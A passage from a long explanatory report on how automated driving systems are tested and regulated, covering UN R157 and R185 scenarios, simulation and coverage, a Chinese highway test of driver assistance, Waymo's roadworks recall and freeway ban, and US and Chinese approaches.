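| 2 m/s² | 72 | 1.5 m/s² | 24 |
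| 3 m/s² | 68 | 1.75 m/s² | 32 |
| 4 m/s² | 64 | 2.0 m/s² | 33 |

The braking needed stays below the value set by the condition, partly because the condition includes a 2 m safety margin, while the measured value is only the braking needed to prevent contact during the test. The number of valid scenarios falls because the simulated ego vehicle can brake at no more than 4.5 m/s², so collisions are more often unavoidable in the harder tests.

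The harder tests found more failures. Flow Planner, a neural network that plans a vehicle's path, failed in 42% of them, compared with 13% when the same cases had no severity condition. A similar system, Diffusion Planner, failed in 11% instead of 8%. Even these tests are mild by R157's standard. The hardest required braking at 4.0 m/s², and a test counts as difficult under model 1 only if 5 m/s² isn't enough. Reports on automatically generated tests should therefore state how much braking the tests require, as this study does, and not just how many would end in a crash without a reaction.

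The language models were the less reliable part of the process. Six of them drafted definitions for 14 types of crash, and 152 of 698 attempts led to a valid scenario. When the same models wrote ordinary program code, 100 of 698 attempts did. In the comparison that the researchers had specified in advance, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. An automatic check rejected 111 of the first drafts, many of which could not have run.

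### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Choosing only the hardest avoidable tests saves a great deal of work if a system that passes them also passes all the easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried this on four open-source driving systems: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones supplied with the simulators Carla and LGSVL. They calculated the hardest avoidable cases from each system's own braking and acceleration. To merge in front of an approaching car, for example, the ego vehicle needs two things:

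- distance of the approaching car ≥ its speed × the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the merge
- distance of the vehicle ahead ≥ the ego vehicle's braking distance at the speed it has reached by then

Testing around these limits revealed crashes or traffic violations in all four systems. At 54 km/h, Autoware should have been able to merge safely whenever the approaching car was at least 101.9 m from the merge point and the vehicle ahead was at least 35.1 m beyond it. With the approaching car at 120 m, it merged safely when the vehicle ahead was 15 to 45 m beyond the merge point. When the vehicle ahead was 50 m or more beyond it, which should have been easier, the approaching car hit the ego vehicle, so testing only the shorter distances would have missed the crash.

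Some of the faults did not cause crashes. Autoware never changed lane in any of the lane-change tests, even with the next vehicle 320 m behind, partly because its safety formula assumes that other drivers brake at only about 1 m/s². A test that counted only collisions would have missed this fault. The Carla system stopped from 18 km/h at an average of 15.6 m/s², far more than tyres can deliver, so it may have passed some tests only because its braking was unrealistic.

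In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues extended the tests to eight systems, four of which use a neural network for the whole driving task. Five of the eight, including all four that use a neural network this way, sometimes failed an easier case after passing a harder one. These failures made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of the cases in the affected scenarios. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that many test methods assume driving software behaves consistently, which it doesn't in simulation.

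The researchers' figures don't support their conclusion that inconsistent systems make testing only the critical cases "completely ineffective". Failures close to the calculated limit were much more common, at up to 71.5% of the cases in one scenario, and critical tests do find those. However, the results do rule out treating a pass in the hardest case as proof that a system would pass all the others. The results come from tests of open-source software in merges, lane changes and junctions, so approved highway systems may behave differently.

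A second finding is that seven of the eight systems braked inconsistently in front of a stationary obstacle. Autoware needed 22.1 m more to stop from 99 km/h when the test started at that speed than when it had already braked to that speed from 108 km/h. For Apollo, the difference was 26.0 m. Part of these differences is physical, because by the limits in the 2024 paper, Autoware takes 1 s to reach its full braking of 5 m/s², and a car that is already braking has completed that build-up. This explains 13.5 m of Autoware's 22.1 m. Whatever the cause, a blocked-lane test at one speed doesn't replace a test that starts at a lower speed, and a complete test description has to state whether the ego vehicle is already braking.

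### Fixed tests and searched tests

Fixed tests are repeatable, so laboratories can compare results, manufacturers know what they have to achieve, and buyers can compare cars. The main weakness of fixed tests is that manufacturers tune their systems to them. This can happen without cheating, because engineers naturally work on the failures they see, and with four known runs they will see only the failures that occur in those runs. A similar problem arises under R157 if an authority always has the lead vehicle brake at the minimum of 6 m/s².

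Parashar and Fan add that fixed tests go out of date as technology improves and can't be adapted to a particular vehicle's weak points. A search adapts to those weak points, so it finds faults that nobody thought to test for. But its results are hard to compare between vehicles. If engineers search for faults in two equally safe systems, using 10,000 runs on one and 1,000 on the other, the first will probably look worse. A regulator can't easily use a failure count that depends on search effort, and a manufacturer could lower its count by searching badly.

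Testing every system on the same cases found by search solves part of the problem. The failure rates of Flow Planner and Diffusion Planner can be compared because Zeng and colleagues generated the city tests without reference to either planner. Cases found by searching against one system will be biased against it, so a fair collection has to include cases found against each system.

The two kinds of test work best in sequence. Developers can search for failures, check that each was avoidable and the ego vehicle's fault, and keep those cases as fixed tests for later software versions. Authorities can publish the ranges and keep the exact values secret until the day of the test. A manufacturer can still tune its system to the ranges, but this comes much closer to making the system safe than tuning it to known values would.

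### What coverage can mean

Testers often summarise a set of tests by its coverage, the share of possible situations it includes. Parashar and Fan point out that the field has no agreed definition of coverage, and the same set of tests can have high coverage by one definition and low coverage by another.

The simplest way to define coverage is to divide each parameter range into intervals and count how many of them the tests have reached. Foretellix uses steps of 10 km/h for speed and 0.5 s for the time gap, and also counts combinations of intervals. With 15 intervals for ego speed and 11 for relative speed, there are 165 combinations. In 21 of these, the lead vehicle would have to drive backwards, so coverage can't exceed 87% unless the tester excludes those combinations.

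One test is enough to mark an interval as covered, even if the system would fail elsewhere in it. At 100 to 110 km/h, the example system stops in time behind a lead vehicle braking at 1 g if the headway is 1.4 s but crashes if it is 1.2 s, and both headways are in the interval from 1.0 to 1.5 s. The count also weights an interval at walking pace the same as one at 130 km/h.

Coverage can instead refer to types of scenario. Zeng and colleagues generated valid tests for 11 of the 37 crash types in NHTSA's older list, and these 11 account for 46.9% of crashes. A single valid scenario was enough to count a type as covered, so the tests do not necessarily cover 46.9% of the danger. Zeng and colleagues had not yet generated a cut-out from recorded traffic.

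A third definition weights each case by how often it occurs on the road, as the Dutch researchers did when they set their ranges. This is the most relevant to everyday driving, but a set of tests could cover 99.9% of braking events and still omit all those above 6 m/s².

Li and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a system that passes the hardest avoidable test is counted as covering all easier tests of the same kind. The tester can then calculate what share of the avoidable cases this includes, so a few dozen runs could replace thousands. The calculation is valid only for a system that behaves consistently, and none of the eight systems they tested was consistent in both braking and accelerating. They recommend designing driving software to be consistent from the start, but admit that it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee this for a neural network that performs the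 whole driving task.

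## What passing these tests shows about safety on the road

A system that passes R157's blocked-lane test has stopped for a few targets on one track, in the weather on the day of the test. Other evidence is needed to show whether it would also stop on a motorway. That evidence can come from independent testers' own track tests, from developers' simulations, which cover far more cases than track tests can, and from driving in traffic, where cars meet situations that nobody staged.

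### A Chinese highway test of driver assistance

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi published tests of driver assistance in 36 production cars, which it ran with the state broadcaster CCTV. It closed a real highway and staged six situations there, most of them with other cars driving nearby. The table compares these situations, as Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes them, with the closest ones in R157.

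| Dongchedi's scenario | Closest situation in R157 | What Dongchedi adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle swerves and reveals a stopped car | Cut-out | Traffic in the next lane |
| Roadworks close the lane at short notice | Fully blocked lane | A forced merge |
| Truck parked partly in the lane beside roadworks | Partly blocked lane | Darkness and a forced merge |
| Unlit car standing across two lanes | Fully blocked lane | Darkness and an unusual angle |
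| Car joins from a ramp and cuts across the lanes | Cut-in | A guardrail that prevents swerving |
| Boar runs across the road | Pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h | A fast-moving animal |

The cars passed only 44 of 183 highway runs, or 24%, according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). In nine city scenarios they passed 44%. They did relatively well with the parked truck, which Bridging News reports 47% avoided. If all 36 cars ran that scenario, they passed about 18% of runs in the other five highway scenarios.

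The figure of 216 crashes in the title of Dongchedi's video is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios, not a count of crashes. Some cars were damaged and dropped out, and for some of the harder tests Dongchedi kept only the best car of each brand, which probably raised the pass rate.

R157's track tests do not include the first scenario, a cut-out with the next lane occupied. Across the tests, many systems tried to swerve before they braked, although cars alongside left no room. They then returned to their lane with too little distance left to stop. If the next lane had been empty, the swerve might well have worked and nobody would have noticed the fault. Dongchedi's driver also said that the cars followed too closely.

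Each car ran each scenario only once, so most of the ranking is unreliable. One Aito model passed three of six runs and another passed one, but two cars with the same one-in-three chance of passing each run would differ by two or more passes about 36% of the time. The top result is less likely to be luck. Two Teslas from 2023, a Model 3 and a Model X, passed five runs each and were the only cars above 80%, according to ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025). A car with a 24% chance of passing each run would pass at least five of six about once in 260 attempts. But even the Model X drove into well-marked roadworks. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails fewer than one run in ten, testers would need 29 passes in a row.

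All 36 cars had driver assistance rather than an ADS, and none had to meet R157's requirements for a blocked lane, so these results don't measure the safety of an ADS. They do show that a collision was avoidable in every situation, since at least one car passed each of them. They also give a reason to distrust simpler tests, because some cars that had passed Dongchedi's earlier tests of automatic emergency braking seemed to do worse with driver assistance switched on. A Xiaomi SU7 began to brake for the stopped car, briefly released the brakes, braked again and crashed.

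Official US ratings now include pass/fail tests of driver assistance. A later-release 2026 Tesla Model Y was the first car to pass them, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. A pass mark is easy for buyers to understand, but it doesn't show the margin. A car that stops 10 cm from a target gets the same result as one that stops 5 m away.

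### What a simulation has to get right

A simulated stop is useful evidence only if the real car would have stopped too. When the simulated car barely stops in time, small errors in the simulation have large effects. Suppose it brakes at 6 m/s² and stops just short of a stationary blocker. The table shows how fast the real car would hit the blocker if it differed from the simulated car in one way.

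| Difference in the real car | Impact speed, starting from 60 km/h | Impact speed, starting from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 5.5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² | 17 km/h | 38 km/h |
| Starts braking 0.1 s later | 16 km/h | 24 km/h |
| Recognises the blocker 10 m later | 39 km/h | 39 km/h |

The first row comes from the braking-distance formula:

impact speed = starting speed × √(1 − real braking / simulated braking)

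Engineers can measure a car's braking and delays on a track and reproduce them in simulation, but its recognition of objects is much harder to reproduce. Some simulations give the driving software the exact position of every object, so they can't show whether the system would notice an overturned truck at night.

Other simulations generate artificial camera images and radar echoes. The recognition software has to succeed and fail with these in the same cases as with real ones, even if they don't look convincing to a person. The only way to check that it does is to compare the artificial data with real recordings of similar objects.

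Simulated traffic also has to react realistically to the ego vehicle. If the simulated driver behind always stops in time, the ego vehicle will never cause a rear-end crash, however hard it brakes.

Testers usually check a simulation by running the same concrete scenarios on a track. This check is weak if the tests are easy. If the real car always stops 30 m short of the target, a simulation in which it recognises the target 10 m too early will still predict every pass correctly. Testers should include cases near the limit and compare when braking starts, how hard the car brakes and how much of the gap remains. Even then, good agreement at 80 km/h on a dry track does little to support simulated results at 130 km/h in rain.

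In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its first method for judging such simulations, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels:

- how well the environment performs
- how its developers built it
- how testers use it

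Checking a simulation's performance alone would probably not be enough. A simulation that matches ten track tests may stop matching them after a software update, or a tester may use it for heavy fog when nobody has compared its results with tests in real fog.

The standard can support the evidence a manufacturer submits for UN approval, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. A policy lead at Wayve, an ADS developer that contributed to the standard, hoped later versions would cover the latest advances in simulation, so the first version presumably doesn't cover all of them. A qualified simulation can also be used to run a badly chosen set of scenarios.

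### Stopped vehicles and closed lanes

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after 11 crashes in which cars using driver assistance hit vehicles at the scene of an earlier incident. Most of the crashes happened after dark. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks that drivers were paying attention. That remedy relies on a human noticing what the system misses, so it would not work for an ADS.

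Waymo's robotaxis do use an ADS. In November 2025, the company began offering freeway rides to the public, and over the following year its cars repeatedly drove into roadworks.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | In six events, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned roadworks |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
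| 5 November | US Route 101 near Burlingame | Three cars enter an active closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing the traffic |

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events, made changes and resumed. It stopped again after the May events and recalled all 3,871 of its systems that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June, but *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) dates the return of passenger rides to late July.

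After the November incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. In its order, which took effect on 11 November, the DMV called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the California closures involved no collisions or injuries.

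Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To get driverless cars back on California's freeways, it has to show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no timeline.

The standard highway scenarios contain very little that resembles these events. In R157's blocked-lane tests, a solid object blocks the lane. The entrance to a closed lane may have only a row of cones with gaps wide enough for a car, and the workers may be several hundred metres farther on. A system could stop for every R157 target and still drive between the cones. R157 gives road construction as an example of an unplanned event that triggers a request for the driver to take over, but a robotaxi has no driver.

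Tests that count only collisions are especially likely to miss the second cause in the recall report, because a car that avoids one hazard by steering into a closed lane still passes. A test also needs at least two hazards to show which one the system prioritizes.

Waymo's record also shows how errors cluster in a fleet. The 16 entries into roadworks in the table happened on only four days. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same place, which different human drivers rarely do. If a system wrongly enters one closure in 1,000, nearly every car in the fleet may enter that closure and none may enter the other 999. Testing seven identical cars at one set of cones therefore gives closer to one result than to seven, and testers learn more from varying the closure than from repeating it.

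### When the automated car is the obstacle

In October 2025, two drivers died in Teslas that had stopped in live freeway lanes. At about 9.25 pm, a truck hit one car in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and knocked it into a second truck. A pickup hit the other from behind on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), which draws on reporting by Electrek, states that Tesla's reports to NHTSA list driver assistance as verified as engaged and the car's speed as zero.

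Tesla redacted the description of both crashes and the software version, so the public can't tell why the cars stopped. The system may have braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped because the driver no longer responded. It's also possible that the driver braked, since NHTSA's reporting rule covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time during the 30 seconds before the crash. Only some of these explanations would point to a fault in the system.

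In the standard scenarios, the stopped vehicle is always ahead of the ego vehicle, but here the car with the system was the one that had stopped, and other vehicles had to avoid it. The tests for needless braking come closest, but they cover sudden braking, so a system that slowed gently to a stop in front of a manhole lid would pass the R157 version.

An ADS can create the same danger even when it works as intended, because it may stop the vehicle if the driver doesn't take over. If a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour, about 20 will reach a car stopped in it for two minutes. If each driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing the car too late, the chance of a crash is about 2%. A test of this manoeuvre should therefore consider where the vehicle stops and how long it stays there, as well as how smoothly it brakes.

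### What driving records can show

Records of real driving include hazards that test designers didn't think of, and if they cover enough distance, they also show how often crashes happen. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. These figures cover all its driving without a human at the wheel. Freeways are a small part of that driving, so the figures don't rule out a serious problem there.

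Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. If a fleet drives a distance d without a death, its death rate is below about 3/d, with 95% confidence. At the US rate given earlier, one death for about every 144 million km, a fleet would have to drive about 430 million km without a death to show that it was no worse than the US average. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. If each were 10 km long, covering that distance would take about a year and eight months, and the company would replace its software many times in that period. Covering it on freeways alone would take much longer.

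Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants companies to report the distance driven with the ADS engaged, because crash counts mean little without it. Similarly, Waymo's cars entered 13 roadworks closures in April and May and three in November, but nobody can tell whether the software had improved without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

Near misses provide evidence sooner. A European Commission document from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), reports a test of indicators for monitoring ADSs, using data from the American driving study SHRP2. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision (TTC) scored 0.832. Guessing would score 0.5.

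That is far better than the 0.684 Cheng and colleagues found for TTC, but the Commission's task was easier. Cheng and colleagues compared crashes with dangerous conflicts that ended safely, while the Commission's comparison was with normal driving. An indicator like this can probably show that a fleet has started to drive too close to other vehicles. It would not have helped with the closed lanes, where the cars may not have been close to anything.

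### What the new UN rules keep of track testing

UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), the set of rules for driverless systems that the UN forum adopted in June 2026, is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth do, R185 takes effect at the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, a parallel text, also covers countries without type approval, such as the United States.

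R157 gives numbers for detection range and required braking, but the new rules take a different approach. Notes on the drafts in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that they rely more on three other things than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria:

- a safety management system, the manufacturer's internal procedures for finding and correcting dangers, which auditors check
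- the manufacturer's safety case, the evidence-backed argument described earlier
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use

The performance requirements in the draft global text are mostly qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the rule that an ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision" and finds no quantitative performance requirements.

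Track tests remain one of three sources of evidence, alongside simulation and driving on public roads. The authority judges whether the three together cover the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the manufacturer has to explain which measure of coverage it used and what target it set. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and so benefits from a strict reading, but the passages it quotes do require assessors to check coverage, though they don't set the target. Because coverage has no agreed definition, a manufacturer also has some room to choose a definition that suits it.

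The authority can also run its own tests, called confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposal for explaining this provision would let assessors use the system description and the safety case to choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Assessors could run these scenarios in simulation. An authority could therefore demand a test with a stopped motorcycle at 130 km/h, but the proposal does not require it to.

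*ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE, gives confirmatory tests a narrower purpose than R157's track tests. They check whether the manufacturer's own results are accurate. If assessors repeat 20 randomly chosen tests and a tenth of the manufacturer's results are wrong, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%. Repeating the manufacturer's tests can't reveal a scenario that the manufacturer forgot, although the proposal lets assessors ask for evidence on additional scenarios.

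The guidance meant to settle these questions is unfinished. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN forum may adopt it in March 2027. R185 is due to take effect about two months earlier. In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in R185 have no matching assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement. A European Commission overview from October also listed testing questions that the first version had left open. Authorities that grant the first approvals will therefore have to make many of these judgements themselves.

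### The United States and China

American law favours fixed tests. Federal vehicle safety standards must be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for approval. A safety case doesn't fit easily into that system, because two competent reviewers can disagree about whether its argument is convincing.

NHTSA's planned rule on testing the driving skills of ADSs (RIN 2127-AM99) follows this tradition. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles meet the requirements, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA aims to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

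NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving systems and accepting comments until at least July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases, driving in work zones and testing methods.

The United States has also supported the UN's global text. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each participating country is expected to start a process for adopting such a text in whole or in part, and to notify the UN forum if it can't. Sidley thinks full adoption in the United States is very unlikely, but that the text may still influence what American regulators accept as good evidence.

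China is taking elements of both approaches. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working group that a Chinese regulation would build on the draft global text and add more detailed provisions. That would fit with GB/T 41798-2022, China's recommended standard for track tests.

### The case for fixed tests, and against

The best argument for fixed tests is that outsiders can check them. A car that hits a stationary motorcycle fails, whatever its manufacturer argues in a safety case. Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe. It also says that comparing a system with a hypothetical careful driver is not enough without objective criteria. In its December 2024 survey of American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles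 detect things as well as a human driver, and another 20% somewhat supported it.

The Dutch authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026 under R171, the UN regulation for driver assistance, and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the review was thorough, whereas anyone with a track and a soft target could repeat a published test.

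Critics of fixed tests can point out that manufacturers may tune their systems to them, and that Waymo's failures involved a situation the standard tests leave out. Regulators could add a test with cones, but the next failure may involve something else. With a safety case, the manufacturer at least has to look for dangers specific to its own system and the roads it uses. A fixed test may also suit one design and not another. For example, a test in which the driver must take over at roadworks makes no sense for a robotaxi.

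Waymo's experience shows the limits of both fixed tests and safety management systems. Its internal safety committee reviewed the April and May events within days and stopped freeway driving, as a safety management system should. But the company twice resumed freeway driving after making changes, and both times its cars drove into another closure. No fixed highway test would have found the problem, but roadworks tests run by an outside tester, with a different layout each time, might have shown sooner that the changes were not enough.

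A test track also can't provide enough tests to show that a system rarely enters closed lanes. To show with 95% confidence that its system enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 approaches to different closures without entering any. A simulation can provide that many if track tests have shown that its cones and signs are realistic.

It seems sensible to keep a small number of fixed tests as a minimum, even for a manufacturer with an excellent safety case. The blocked lane should be one of them because a collision would be so severe and the test is cheap. Failing it should be enough for an authority to refuse approval, but a manufacturer whose system passes would still have to show by other means how it handles everything the track tests don't cover. R185 allows this approach but lets each authority choose its tests, so a system could face a demanding track test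 in one country and almost none in another.
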